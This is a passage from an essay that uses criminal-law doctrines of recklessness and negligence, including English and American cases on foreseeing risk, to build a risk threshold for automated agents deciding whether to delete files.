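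None of these numbers comes from the law, and *t* = 0.10 is only an illustration. The closest legal equivalent is an example the Colorado Supreme Court gave in *People v. Hall* (2000), a manslaughter case. Someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk, although the chance of death is at most one in six. The court thought that a fairly high probability of a very minor harm would probably not be a substantial risk.

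There is a decent argument for doing without exact numbers. Burri imagines a dog owner in a country with one serious dog-walking accident per million hours of walks. The owner has a pit bull and doesn't know how to adjust that rate for that dog on that street. Likewise, an automated agent may know how often old folders turn out to matter but have no reliable way to adjust for the stranger's name on this one. It can still produce a number, but only a rough one.

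The word "substantial" could set a floor below which no risk is reckless, however bad the reasons for taking it; Simons uses 5% as an example. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air to frighten a neighbour and thinks there is a 1% chance of killing somebody. This wouldn't be reckless as to death under a 5% floor, but it would be if there were no floor, because frightening the neighbour doesn't justify even a small risk. The commentaries mostly suggest a floor, but one footnote accepts that smaller risks might be enough when there is "no pretense of any justification". The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *The Essence of Culpability* (2009) that how substantial a risk must be depends on how justifiable it is. Simons also favours removing the floor, or at least making an exception for people with especially bad reasons.

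The floor matters most when an agent could easily find out more. Johnson discusses Pierce, a nineteenth-century Massachusetts doctor who killed a patient by keeping her in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days. Suppose Pierce knew almost nothing about kerosene. If he could only treat her or not, the hoped-for benefits might seem to outweigh a slight risk. But he could also have first checked the medical books in the local library. Unless the delay would have harmed the patient, checking would have kept all the benefits of the treatment, so those benefits can't justify treating her without checking.

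*B* should therefore be only what an agent gains by acting now instead of checking first. If the agent can message the folder's apparent owner, that gain may be a few minutes saved, and *t* is close to 0. This deals with agents that avoid evidence better than section 2.02(7) or *Global-Tech* does, because it also works at low credences. But a 5% floor would remove much of this benefit, since any agent with a credence below 0.05 could still delete without checking. From here on, *t* = 0.10 assumes that there is no quick way to check.

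### Do purpose and knowledge reduce to recklessness?

Alexander and Ferzan want to replace all the grades of fault with recklessness alone. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), a review of their book, explains that their account has two variables: how probable the actor believes the harm to be, and the actor's reasons for risking it. Knowledge is the extreme case of the first, with *c* close to 1 and therefore above *t* unless the reasons are extraordinary. Purpose is ordinarily an extreme case of the second. Wanting somebody dead is one of the worst reasons for risking their death, so *B* is zero or less, and even a tiny *c* is above *t*.

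This solves the problem of the gunman and the delivery driver, who both have a *c* of 0.01. The gunman's *t* is 0, while the driver's is higher, and could be well above 0.01 if he were rushing a patient to hospital. A constraint based on this model wouldn't need a separate clause for purpose, because *t* already includes the reasons for acting.

It also condemns some people who seem fairly harmless. Simons imagines Franklin, who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes someone will bump into him and get hurt. His *t* is 0, so his walk is criminal. In a casebook example, a man gives his hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash. She would probably be glad to have it, since the flight is as safe as any other. Simons thinks consent, or a small benefit to somebody, can make a very small risk acceptable even when the aim is vile. *B* would then have to include the trip's benefit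 to the aunt as well as what her nephew wants.

Simons also doubts that the two variables rank people correctly. Kim and Larry both want to kill the same man. Larry fires from point-blank range, with a 99% chance of success. Kim fires from across the room to make it more of a challenge, and has only a 30% chance. She doesn't seem much less culpable, although her *c* is much lower. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, an article in the California Law Review, objects to the Code's ranking because a person who kills on purpose but reluctantly may show more concern for the victim than someone who is callously reckless. These disputes are about how much to blame people, whereas a constraint only has to settle whether Kim and Larry may shoot, and both are above any plausible *t*.

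Simons borrows two cases from Leo Katz that are more of a problem for the constraint. One driver, rushing to hospital, can save five passengers only by certainly killing a pedestrian. Another can save one passenger by taking a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian. The ratio of passengers saved to expected pedestrian deaths is five to one in both cases, but killing the pedestrian for certain seems much harder to justify. Simons concludes that knowledge differs from recklessness in kind, not just in degree.

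The formula can't separate these cases, whatever weight *w* we give to a pedestrian's death:

- For the driver who is certain to kill, *c* = 1 and *t* = 5/*w*, so the rule forbids driving on if *w* is at least 5.
- For the driver taking the 20% risk, *c* = 0.2 and *t* = 1/*w*, so the rule again forbids driving on if *w* is at least 5.

To permit only the second, *t* would need a ceiling between 0.2 and 1 that no amount of good could raise. A constraint implies some such ceiling, at least for harms like killing. The fixed-weight approach has one because it caps the value of the lives saved, and with the weights used earlier its *t* can never exceed 0.10. But a ceiling that doesn't depend on reasons closely resembles the knowledge threshold *k*, though it may be lower. So Alexander and Ferzan's account can probably absorb purpose, with some adjustments, but a constraint still needs something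 like a knowledge rule alongside the moving threshold.

### Must the risk be real?

*The Reasonableness in Recklessness* (Stark, 2019) uses another scholar's example, in which Falecia phones Warner Brothers Studios as a joke and threatens to drug everyone there to death. She doesn't want to terrorise anybody, but she believes there is a substantial risk that she will. In fact there isn't, because she sounds exactly like the cartoon character Tweety Bird.

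Stark argues that a person should not normally count as reckless unless it is reasonable for her to believe that she is exposing others to a risk. Alexander and Ferzan judge her by her own estimate of the risk, and think there is no "real" risk to compare it with. Johnson illustrates why with a Pennsylvania murder case. A man named Malone put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at a friend and pulled the trigger three times. The court put the chance of death at 60% or more. But the bullet was in the third chamber, so, given all the facts, the chance of death was 0% on the first two pulls and 100% on the third.

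Any probability between 0 and 1 therefore depends on leaving some facts out. Alexander and Ferzan object to leaving out whatever a reasonable person wouldn't know, because they see no principled way to decide what this imaginary person knows about, say, a particular breed of dog.

Johnson thinks they have missed an alternative, which is to calculate the risk from what the actor *knows*, as distinct from what he merely believes:

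1. Take the facts the actor knows. A belief must at least be true and justified to count, so mistaken beliefs drop out, as do facts the actor hasn't discovered.
2. Fill in background knowledge by presuming that the actor knows what other people in the community know, unless there is evidence that he doesn't.
3. Work out how probable all this makes the harm, giving no weight to the actor's own estimate.
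4. Decide whether a risk of that size was substantial and unjustifiable.

These steps determine whether the conduct was wrongful, which is a separate question from whether the actor deserves condemnation for it. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard*, draws a similar distinction and criticises the usual American definitions of these offences for conflating the two.

Johnson has a good textual argument. The Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence refer to "the circumstances known to him", but its section on criminal attempts refers to the circumstances "as he believes them to be". Johnson traces the first phrase to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes and argues that Herbert Wechsler, the Code's chief drafter, chose it deliberately. American courts also routinely judge probability from known facts when they review police searches. A search usually requires that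 the facts known to the officer make it sufficiently probable that there is something to find, regardless of how sure the officer felt.

Alexander and Ferzan object that people often know too little for us to work out a risk from their knowledge. Suppose David believes he is driving at 80 miles per hour, but his speedometer is broken and he is doing 50. On their view, we can't work out the risk from what David knows, because he doesn't know his speed. Johnson answers that David still knows that the dial reads 80 and that speedometers are usually accurate. He may also know that the speed limit is 50 and that most other cars are overtaking him. Together these facts support some probability of harm, even though David's belief about his speed is false.

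The calculated risk is very close to the rational credence *r*, but the two can differ. Johnson considers two mothers, Abby and Becky, who each leave a gun within reach of their children. They have equally good reasons to think their guns don't work, but only Abby is right. Abby seems to know that her gun is harmless, and Becky can't know this about hers, so Becky's calculated risk is higher. Johnson replies by appealing to the conditions for knowledge, which exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. Whether or not this reply succeeds, a mother deciding where to leave a gun can't tell whether she is in Abby's position or Becky's. It seems simpler for a constraint to use *r*, which is the same for both mothers because their evidence is the same.

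There are then two ways to write the rule. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, an agent is reckless if *c* ≥ *t*. If the risk must also be real in Johnson's sense, or the belief in it must be reasonable in Stark's sense, the agent is reckless only if both *c* ≥ *t* and *r* ≥ *t*.

### Three storage agents and a threshold of 0.10

The two versions of the rule disagree about only one of the agents:

| Agent | *c* | *r* | Reckless to delete if its own estimate is enough? | Reckless to delete if the evidence must agree? |
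|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.02 | 0.40 | No | No |
| Underconfident | 0.30 | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| Well-calibrated | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |

The first version of the rule gives these same verdicts for any *t* above 0.02 and up to 0.30, and the second version gives them for any *t* above 0.02 and up to 0.40.

Under section 2.02(5) of the Code, proof of recklessness satisfies a requirement of negligence. This makes sense if there was a substantial risk to notice, because someone who notices such a risk and ignores it is at least as much at fault as someone who should have noticed it and didn't. But a reasonable person who read the underconfident agent's logs would put the risk at about 1%, well below the threshold. If the agent's own estimate is enough for recklessness, it is reckless without meeting the definition of negligence. A court could still treat it as negligent under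 section 2.02(5), but only by substituting recklessness for negligence. In general, recklessness guarantees negligence only if *r* ≥ *t* whenever *c* ≥ *t*, and this fails for any agent that overestimates a risk by enough to cross the threshold.

Requiring the evidence to support the agent's estimate closes the gap, but only by clearing the underconfident agent of recklessness altogether. One objection is that this agent is willing to delete a folder when it thinks there is a three in ten chance that the folder holds someone's only copy, and next time its estimate may be right. Its developers would have good reason to retrain it. Alexander has also argued that recklessness, judged by a person's own estimate of the risk, sets the limit on what that person may do.

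On the other hand, stopping the agent does little for the people the constraint is meant to protect. If it deleted a thousand folders like this one, about 10 people would lose their work, which is a lower risk than the threshold *t* = 0.10 allows. The agent can't recognize this while its credence stays at 0.30, so its most useful option is to check the logs again.

The overconfident agent is much more dangerous, with about 400 losses per thousand deletions. It is aware of some risk but thinks the risk is tiny. Courts disagree about people like this. In a 1975 New York case, a man claimed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him in the chest without hurting him. He put three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest, and the man died. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider negligent homicide as well as reckless manslaughter, since the defendant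 might not have perceived the risk. But a Texas court upheld a verdict of reckless manslaughter after a contest to see whether a woman could flip open a knife before the defendant drew a loaded gun. It apparently did not matter to the court whether the defendant had thought the danger was minimal.

If the rule depends only on the agent's own estimate of the risk, and that estimate is low, both versions let it delete the folder. The well-calibrated agent has to keep the same folder because it understood the logs correctly.

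## Negligence: missing a risk a reasonable person would have noticed

If criminal law covers people who are too sure that an act is safe, like the overconfident storage agent, it does so under negligence. Under Section 2.02(2)(d) of the American Law Institute's Code, a person is negligent if they "should be aware" of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and their failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

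### Two credences and one threshold

Let *t* again be the probability at which a risk becomes substantial and unjustifiable. A negligent agent's own estimate is below *t*, but the estimate its evidence supports is not:

*c* < *t* ≤ *r*

The overconfident agent fits the negligence formula because 0.02 < 0.10 ≤ 0.40. The well-calibrated agent noticed the risk, so it is reckless rather than negligent.

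Negligence also requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. An agent with a *c* of 0.09 and an *r* of 0.11 satisfies the inequality, but careful people often misjudge risks by two percentage points. Because of this requirement, Simons (2002), in *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law*, compares the Code's negligence to "gross" negligence in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

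Simons separates two ways of missing a risk. A driver who changes lanes without thinking about his blind spot is inadvertent, because he forms no belief about it. A driver who thinks about it and wrongly concludes that the lane is clear is mistaken, as is the overconfident agent. An agent that deleted the folder without considering whose it was would be inadvertent and would have no *c*, so the left half of the formula has to cover missing estimates as well as low ones. Simons also considers somebody who, like the overconfident agent, is aware of a very slight risk and should have inferred that it was substantial. He thinks it would be plausible to call this person reckless, but the Code apparently treats him as only negligent.

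A person can be careless without overlooking a risk. When a surgeon's hand slips, the fault may lie in the movement rather than in any belief about the risk. An automated agent could likewise judge correctly which folder is safe to delete, then mistype the path and delete a different one.

Combining negligence with recklessness gives a simple result. Suppose a constraint forbids both, and recklessness requires the evidence to support the agent's estimate. The constraint then forbids acting in two cases:

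- *c* ≥ *t* and *r* ≥ *t* (recklessness)
- *c* < *t* and *r* ≥ *t* (negligence)

Together, these cover every value of *c*, so the constraint forbids acting exactly when *r* ≥ *t*, which is the rational-credence reading. If the agent's own estimate is enough for recklessness, the constraint forbids acting when either *c* or *r* reaches *t*, so it also stops the underconfident agent.

### Starting from what the defendant knew

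Because the Code refers to "the circumstances known to him", Johnson's 2006 article *Beyond Belief* takes the test to be how the risk would have looked to a reasonable person who knew exactly what the defendant knew. On this interpretation, negligence is close to the rational-credence reading, because it depends on what a reasonable person would infer from the facts the defendant had.

According to the Code's official commentaries, the jury judges the risk in negligence cases by "an objective view of the situation as it actually existed". Taken literally, that is a fact-relative test. Johnson calls the passage embarrassing because it does not account for the Code's phrase about circumstances known to the defendant. New York's definition of criminal negligence, which Open Casebook reprints, omits that phrase, so its text does not require a jury to start from the defendant's information.

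Police searches show what the phrase excludes. Drug traffickers sometimes use patchouli oil to hide the smell of marijuana. The smell of patchouli in a car helps to justify a search only if the officer knew about this practice, even though the association with trafficking is real. Johnson makes a similar point about Pierce, who treated his patient with kerosene in the 1880s. The same treatment would have been just as likely to kill in 1853, when kerosene was new, but its *r* would have been lower because hardly anyone would have known that kerosene was poisonous.

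A defendant can reasonably believe that an act is safe and still be unreasonable in doing it, so the test can't be reduced to whether the belief was reasonable. Johnson's *Beyond Belief* explains this using the case of Christopher Wilson, who shot a friend and said he had thought the gun was unloaded. A federal court held that a reasonable belief that the gun was unloaded would rule out recklessness. But suppose the evidence made it 90% likely that the gun was unloaded, which could be good grounds for believing it. Johnson assigns a value of 1 to a harmless click and the laugh that follows, and −100 to a death. The expected value of pulling the trigger is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, compared with about 0 for leaving the gun alone. With these values, *t* is about 0.01, so a 10% chance that the gun was loaded is too high to justify pulling the trigger.

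The same is true of the storage folder. An *r* of 0.40 means that deletion is more likely than not to be harmless, so an agent could reasonably believe it is harmless and still be negligent in going ahead.

### Joe's mole and Jane's classroom

All this assumes that there is a fact about what a person's evidence supports. Alexander denied this in 2023, arguing that we can't separate the evidence a person has from what the person already knows and can do.

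In one of Alexander's examples, Joe sees a large dark mole on Ann's back. A dermatologist would recognise it as a melanoma, but Joe doesn't know the signs of skin cancer and sees nothing to worry about. Alexander thinks Joe has no evidence of melanoma. Perhaps Joe could have learned the signs at a screening clinic near his home, or once knew them and has forgotten. We might criticise him for skipping the clinic, but that doesn't change what he can infer from the mole now.

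His other example concerns skill. Jane, a schoolteacher who doesn't understand probability, has 40 children in her class. Somebody asks her how likely it is that two of them share a birthday. She compares 40 with 365 and answers about one in nine, or 0.11. To get the right answer, we can work out the chance that all the birthdays differ. The second child must avoid one date, the third must avoid two, and so on up to the fortieth, who must avoid 39:

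364/365 × 363/365 × … × 326/365 ≈ 0.11

The chance that at least two children share a birthday is therefore about 0.89. Jane's figure happens to be very close to the chance that no two do. Alexander says that a mathematician in her place would have evidence for 0.89, but that Jane, with her skills, does not.

He concludes that "what the evidence supports" can mean only what the person actually believes or what some imaginary person with different information and skills would believe. We could give that imaginary person any information and skills we liked, so the standard is arbitrary and gives us no grounds for criticising anyone. If he is right, *r* is either *c* itself or an arbitrary number, and the rational-credence reading fails along with negligence.

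### Keep the facts and correct the inference

Joe doesn't know that moles like this one are often cancerous. Jane has all the facts she needs, since she knows how many children there are and how many days are in a year, but she combines them wrongly. Johnson's method calculates risk from what a person knows, so it leaves Joe's *r* low and puts Jane's at 0.89.

So this reply is compatible with everything Alexander says about Joe. It conflicts only with what he says about Jane, and the case against him there is good, because how strongly a set of facts supports a conclusion doesn't depend on who assesses them. Johnson quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that once we settle what somebody knows, what is probable for that person no longer depends on anyone's opinion.

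Another of Johnson's examples avoids the difficulty about skill. A driver overtakes on a blind curve and hits an oncoming car. She says she thought the chance of meeting one was remote. But she knows that she usually passes about 20 oncoming cars on her ten-minute commute, and that overtaking would keep her in the wrong lane for about 20 seconds. At that rate she would meet two-thirds of a car on average. If the cars arrive at random, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 49%. Her estimate conflicts with other things she knew, so we can see that it was wrong without imagining a person with different information.

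But the method needs a limit. If *r* reflected every inference that the known facts support, anyone shown a very large number would have overwhelming evidence of its prime factors. Yet nobody is careless for failing to work out factors that even a fast computer might take centuries to find. So *r* must reflect only the inferences that a reasonable person would draw, though Alexander could object that this level of skill is as arbitrary as any other.

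He would be partly right, since nobody can say exactly how good at reasoning a reasonable person is. But the reasonable person now only has to reason from the defendant's facts, without supplying new ones. A rough estimate of *r* is also often good enough. If sensible ways of reading the storage logs put *r* anywhere between 0.20 and 0.60, we still know that it is above 0.10.

A harder problem is that facts and skills can be difficult to tell apart. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma without being able to list the signs. If that ability is a kind of knowledge, Joe lacks a fact, but if it is a skill, he is in the same position as Jane and we would have to correct his inference too. Johnson presumes that people know what others in their community know, which only partly solves the problem. Joe could rebut this presumption by showing that he had never learned the signs, but we still wouldn't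 know how to treat someone who has learned them and fails to apply them.

### What the person could have noticed

To judge negligence, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked first whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether the accused could have taken them, given his own mental and physical capacities. We can similarly set *r* to the credence the person would have reached by making proper use of the abilities he had.

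On this view, Joe's *r* is low if he never learned the signs, but it may be high if he learned them last year and would have remembered them with a moment's thought. Jane's case is less clear. She could not have worked out the right number, 0.89. But for a class of two children, her method gives 2/365 when the answer is plainly 1/365, and a schoolteacher could have noticed that. She could therefore have discovered that her method was unreliable and asked somebody else.

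*State v. Williams* (1971), decided by the Court of Appeals of Washington, is a real case of this kind. A couple failed to get medical attention for their 17-month-old child, who died. The husband was a 24-year-old labourer with a sixth-grade education, and the wife was 20. They had not realised how ill the child was. The court upheld their manslaughter convictions, explaining that the state's statutes then required only ordinary negligence, meaning a lack of ordinary caution, and not a gross deviation. Hart would also have asked whether these particular parents were able to recognise the danger. Courts have struggled with defendants who could not meet the ordinary standard, such as the 14-year-old girl in the English case *Elliott v C*.

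Scholars disagree about whether a negligent person could have noticed the risk. Alexander and Ferzan argue that a person has no control, at the critical moment, over a risk that doesn't come to mind. In *Author's Reply*, Sifferd and Fagan (2021) instead base responsibility on mental abilities that a person has over time, including focusing attention, switching between tasks, planning and holding back an impulse. They argue that a person with these abilities could have used them to notice the risk, even if the person was not using them when it mattered.

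The main example is a father called Bert, who forgot that it was his weekend with his two young children and flew to Las Vegas, leaving them home alone. For a conviction, Illinois law required that he had left them "knowingly". The judge convicted him anyway, saying, "The state doesn't just let parents forget about their children." This looks wrong as a ruling on knowledge, but a finding of negligence would have been natural, because Bert knew he had children and a custody schedule, and nothing suggests that he was unable to remember them.

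### Tracing the mistake to an earlier choice

A third approach is to accept the person's belief as it is and look for an earlier careless choice that led to it. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to notice a pedestrian, but he chose to drink when he could still have foreseen the danger.

Alexander can accept much of this. If Joe skipped the clinic knowing that he was taking an undue risk, skipping it was reckless. That makes the earlier choice wrong, but Alexander insists that it does not make Joe wrong to act later on the beliefs he then has. If Joe did not realise that skipping the clinic was risky, the earlier choice was at most negligent, and we need an *r* for that choice too. Tracing therefore either ends at a reckless choice or raises the same problem again.

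Tracing blame to an earlier choice also does not account for ordinary lapses. Bert, who forgot his children, may never have made a choice that he could have recognised as likely to make him forget them. Sifferd and Fagan reject tracing as a general explanation of negligence and rely on Bert's abilities instead.

English judges refused to apply a version of this approach to Honey Rose, an optometrist who failed to examine a boy's eyes properly. Five months later, he died of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. A proper examination would have shown an abnormality that pointed to the condition, according to ICLR's *Regina v Rose (Honey)* (2017). But the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter because the jury should not have considered what she would have known if she had done her job, the Law Gazette reported. *Rose v Regina*, a summary of the case,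 quotes the court's view that judges must assess knowledge and risk "objectively and prospectively as at the moment of breach".

This protects people from hindsight, but it can also favor an optometrist who doesn't look at the back of the eye, because she has less evidence and so a lower *r* than one who looks, misreads what she sees and may be guilty. A constraint can avoid this by treating the failure to look as a separate act with its own risk. The rule would then be to examine the eye, and Rose could have followed it without knowing what she would find. Her failure to do so breached her statutory duty whether or not this boy was ill.

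### Does a negligent person deserve blame?

Even if *r* is well defined, it may be wrong to punish somebody for failing to notice a risk. Alexander and Ferzan say that parents who forget their child are negligent but not culpable. In *The Innocence of Negligence*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd examines attempts to show that negligence is blameworthy, including the idea that it reveals a blameworthy character, and concludes that they all fail. She considers negligence liability a form of strict liability.

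Hurd and Michael Moore had earlier described negligence as a residual category that groups the clumsy and the stupid with the weak and the selfish. These people have little in common except that they don't qualify for a higher grade of fault. Scholars disagree about how sceptical Hurd and Moore are of responsibility for negligence. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me*, lists them with the sceptics, whereas Sifferd and Fagan cite them among those who accept it.

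Hart is the classic defender of blaming people for negligence. Greenberg also discusses Joseph Raz, who held that we are responsible for what we do even when our reasoning fails. If people disowned every lapse in something they normally do reliably, they would be denying that they had the ability. Raz's argument seems right about Bert, but it gives no reason to blame Joe, who never had the ability to recognise a melanoma.

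Douglas Husak, another sceptic, objects that nobody can respond to a reason without being aware of it. Sifferd and Fagan reply that the abilities they have in mind also shape what people become aware of. Parents can make a habit of checking the calendar, and the threat of blame gives them a reason to. This is a decent argument for holding people responsible, but it partly justifies blame by its effects, so it may not persuade someone who thinks blame must be deserved. *Minding Negligence* tries to answer the sceptics on their own terms by arguing that criminal negligence involves a mental state the person actually has, not merely one he should have had.

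The Code's commentaries offer a compromise in which people deserve condemnation for missing a risk out of "insensitivity to the interests of others", but not for missing it through an "intellectual failure to grasp" what the known facts mean. Johnson treats this as a separate question from whether the risk was unjustifiable, so an error like Jane's could make an act wrong without making her culpable. The philosopher Nico Cornell goes further in an essay that Jotwell reviews, arguing that even in morality, the wrong of negligence need not involve blame.

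If wrongness and blame can be separated in this way, the sceptics have not refuted the rational-credence reading. Hurd's comparison with strict liability is also a poor fit for a constraint. Strict liability holds people responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen, whereas a rule against acting when *r* ≥ *t* permits acts that cause such harm. The rule also forbids deleting the storage folder even if the folder turns out to be empty. The argument that *r* is arbitrary is a more serious objection.

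### Four verdicts on the overconfident agent

The overconfident agent took a stranger's files for leftover temporary data, and the verdict on it depends on how we fix *r*:

| What fixes *r* | *r* at the time of deletion | Negligent if *t* = 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's present information and skills, as Alexander proposes | 0.02 | No |
| The facts it knows, with its inference corrected | 0.40 | Yes |
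| What it had the ability to notice | Up to 0.40 if it can recognise a stranger's files; otherwise close to 0.02 | Depends on its abilities |
| Its present belief, traced to an earlier careless choice | 0.02 | Not for deleting, but perhaps for the earlier choice |

Correcting the inference protects the stranger most, because an agent can't lower its *r* by reasoning badly. It also requires no view about what the agent deserves.

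Under the ability test, a usually reliable agent is at fault for a single lapse, because it clearly had the ability to do better. Worryingly, an agent that habitually misjudges such folders, as the overconfident agent does, may escape blame because it lacks that ability, although it destroys far more work. Developers could investigate by asking the agent directly who owns the files. If it gives the stranger's name, it could have noticed the risk but failed to use what it could recognise.

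Tracing makes the verdict depend on the agent's history. Suppose it had skipped the server's ownership records an hour earlier to save time. That choice might have been careless, and a constraint could forbid it directly. But if the agent misreads such folders because of how its developers trained it, it may never have made a careless choice that led to the belief, and the earlier choices to examine would be the developers'.

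## How courts have moved between actual awareness and the reasonable person

English judges have at different times tested recklessness by the defendant's actual awareness and by what a reasonable person would have noticed. From 1981 to 2003, a person could commit criminal damage recklessly without noticing any risk, but before and after that period he could not. The law on rape moved in the opposite direction to the 2003 change, from what the defendant actually believed toward what a reasonable person would have believed.

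### A gas meter in Bradford

The awareness test comes from the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham was short of money, so he went into the cellar of an empty house, tore the gas meter off the wall and took the eight shillings inside. He didn't turn off the stop tap, which was within two feet of the meter. Gas seeped through a wall of loosely cemented rubble and partly suffocated Sarah Wade, who was asleep next door.

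Prosecutors charged Cunningham with "maliciously" causing Mrs Wade to take a noxious thing and so endangering her life. The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked. Stealing a gas meter is wicked, so under that direction the jury could convict him of endangering her for the theft alone. The appeal court quashed the conviction. It held that malice meant either intending that particular kind of harm, or foreseeing that it might happen and going ahead anyway. The jury should have decided whether he foresaw that removing the meter might injure someone. The judges thought a jury could have convicted him on this test, but they weren't sure it would have.

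The Criminal Damage Act 1971 replaced "maliciously" with "reckless", and at first the courts kept the same test. *Recklessness* (Crosby, 2008) cites a 1979 ruling that a defendant must have been aware of the risk at some point, even if he then pushed the thought away. Stephenson, the defendant in that case, had schizophrenia. He settled down to sleep in a hollow in a haystack, lit a fire to keep warm and burned the stack. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because his illness might have kept him from thinking of the danger.

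### An obvious risk is enough

In 1981 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, abandoned this test in *Caldwell*. A drunk man had set fire to the hotel where he worked while guests were inside. He admitted damaging property, but said he had been too drunk to think about the danger to the guests. Lord Diplock, for the majority, held that a person was reckless about damaging property if two things were true:

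1. His act in fact created an obvious risk of damage.
2. He either gave no thought to the possibility of a risk, or recognised some risk and went on anyway.

Recognising some risk was already enough for recklessness under *Cunningham*. A person who gave the risk no thought could now also be reckless if it would have been obvious to an "ordinary prudent individual".

Diplock's main reason was that he saw two states of mind as equally blameworthy. Rage or drink can stop a person from thinking about a risk at all, or can let him notice it without grasping how serious it is. Diplock also wanted to spare juries a meticulous analysis of the thoughts that had passed through a defendant's mind.

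A narrower rule would have dealt with the drunk arsonist. Under section 2.08(2) of the American Law Institute's Code, if people get themselves drunk and miss a risk they would have noticed sober, their unawareness is "immaterial" when the offence requires recklessness. This replaces *c* with the credence the same person would have had sober, rather than the credence of a prudent stranger. Diplock quoted the section with approval, and Crosby takes this as a hint that he may not have meant to convict people who could never have seen the risk. Lord Bingham, who later led the House of Lords in overruling *Caldwell*, doubted this because the *Caldwell* majority had also overruled the haystack case.

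The new test covered people who never thought about a risk and people who recognised some risk, but not those who considered the matter and wrongly concluded that there was no risk. Several scholars pointed out this gap, but no defendant ever successfully relied on it. Shimmen, a martial arts enthusiast, tried to after he broke a shop window with a kick he had meant to stop just short of the glass. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court decided that he had recognised some remaining risk, because he thought only that he had removed as much of it as possible.

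The gap matters for automated agents because a confident mistake is what makes the overconfident storage agent dangerous. If a credence of 0.02 counts as recognising some risk, that agent is reckless under *Caldwell*. An agent that never considered whose folder it was would also be reckless. But an agent that studied the same logs and settled on a credence of exactly 0 would not be, even though its mistake was the worst of the three. Diane Birch, a criminal law scholar, thought the distinction could be morally flawed, since a person who sees the need for precautions but takes them incompetently may be better than one who wrongly concludes there is no risk.

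J. C. Smith, another critic, imagined an expert who notices a danger that ordinary people would miss. The danger isn't "obvious", so the expert might be acquitted even though his *c* and *r* are both high. Alan Norrie reads Diplock's test as requiring an obvious risk only when the defendant gave the risk no thought. On either reading, the ordinary prudent person is a poor proxy for *r* whenever the defendant knows more than that person would.

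### Children and fires

*Elliott v C* (1983) exposed the same weakness in a different way. A 14-year-old girl of low intelligence, who was in a remedial class at school, started a fire with white spirit in a garden shed, and the shed burned down. The magistrates acquitted her because they took *Caldwell* to require a risk that was obvious to her. The prosecution appealed and won. The risk only had to be obvious to a reasonably prudent person, even if she might not have seen it had she stopped to think.

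The court judged the girl by somebody else's credence, which goes further than the rational-credence reading. It did not consider what she could have noticed with her own abilities, as Hart's approach does. On that approach, her *r* may have been as low as her *c*. Nor did the court keep the facts she knew and correct her inference, which would have made *r* depend on whether she knew how white spirit burns.

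The judges in *Elliott* were critical of *Caldwell*, but it bound them. A year later, in *Regina v Stephen Malcolm R*, the Court of Appeal was also concerned about the principle, but noted that the House of Lords could have made an allowance for age in *Elliott* if it had wanted to. The Court of Appeal also had little doubt that comparing this defendant with a boy of his own age would have produced the same result.

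The House of Lords reconsidered *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). The defendants were two boys aged 11 and 12. According to the Law Gazette, they went into the yard behind a shop in the early hours and set fire to some newspapers. They threw the burning papers under a wheelie bin and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Neither boy had realised that this might happen. The Court of Appeal had followed *Caldwell*. *Carry on Caldwell*, a comment on that ruling, describes the case as the latest to raise the problem of young people charged with criminal damage.

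The Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the convictions. Lord Bingham thought conviction for a serious crime should depend on the defendant's own culpable state of mind. He considered it unjust to convict anyone, least of all a child, because somebody else would have realised the danger. The Lords rejected an objective test adjusted for age because they expected an exception for youth to lead to further arbitrary distinctions. Under the test they adopted, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

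The drawback is that a jury must now acquit an adult who could easily have seen the danger and didn't. Crosby would prefer juries to consider why the person gave the risk no thought. A man who overlooks a danger because he is in a rage would be guilty if he was capable of foreseeing it, while a child who couldn't have foreseen it would not be. Smith objected to proposals of this kind because nobody has a principle for deciding which causes should excuse. If shock or fatigue can excuse a person, why not absent-mindedness brought on by worry? Crosby partly answers this with the case of a driver who hears shocking news from a passenger and then misses a hazard. The driver's guilt would depend on whether there was a chance to pull over.

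Courts soon used the awareness test outside criminal damage. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 2003)*, the court applied it to misconduct in public office. The case concerned police officers who had stood by while a prisoner lay dying on the floor of a custody suite.

### One fire and two tests

The reasonable person standard survived elsewhere in English law, as the Court of Appeal's *Farnon & Anor, R v* (2015) shows. In 2013 a boy of 14 and a girl who had just turned 16 went into a derelict building in Croydon with friends and set fire to a duvet lying on a pile of tyres. Thick smoke filled the basement within five minutes and killed a homeless man.

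The jury acquitted both teenagers of arson reckless as to endangering life, which required that they were actually aware of a risk to life, and convicted them only of simple arson. It also convicted both of manslaughter, where the test was whether "all sober and reasonable people" would have recognised that somebody might suffer some physical harm, however slight.

The reasonable person in this test knows what the defendant knew. The boy had admitted that people slept in the building. But the test makes no allowance for poor reasoning. The boy had an IQ of between 68 and 74, and a psychologist testified that his answers in police interviews should be judged as if a six-year-old had given them. The test resembles Johnson's way of calculating a risk, which keeps the facts a person knows and corrects the inference.

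The defence asked the Court of Appeal to extend *R v G* to manslaughter. The judges refused because the reasonable-person test had been settled law since at least 1943 and they thought any change was a matter for Parliament. They also doubted that a different test would have helped the teenagers. The jury had found that the teenagers foresaw damage to the building and the possibility that someone was inside, so the teenagers had probably realised that somebody might suffer at least some harm.

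### Consent went the other way

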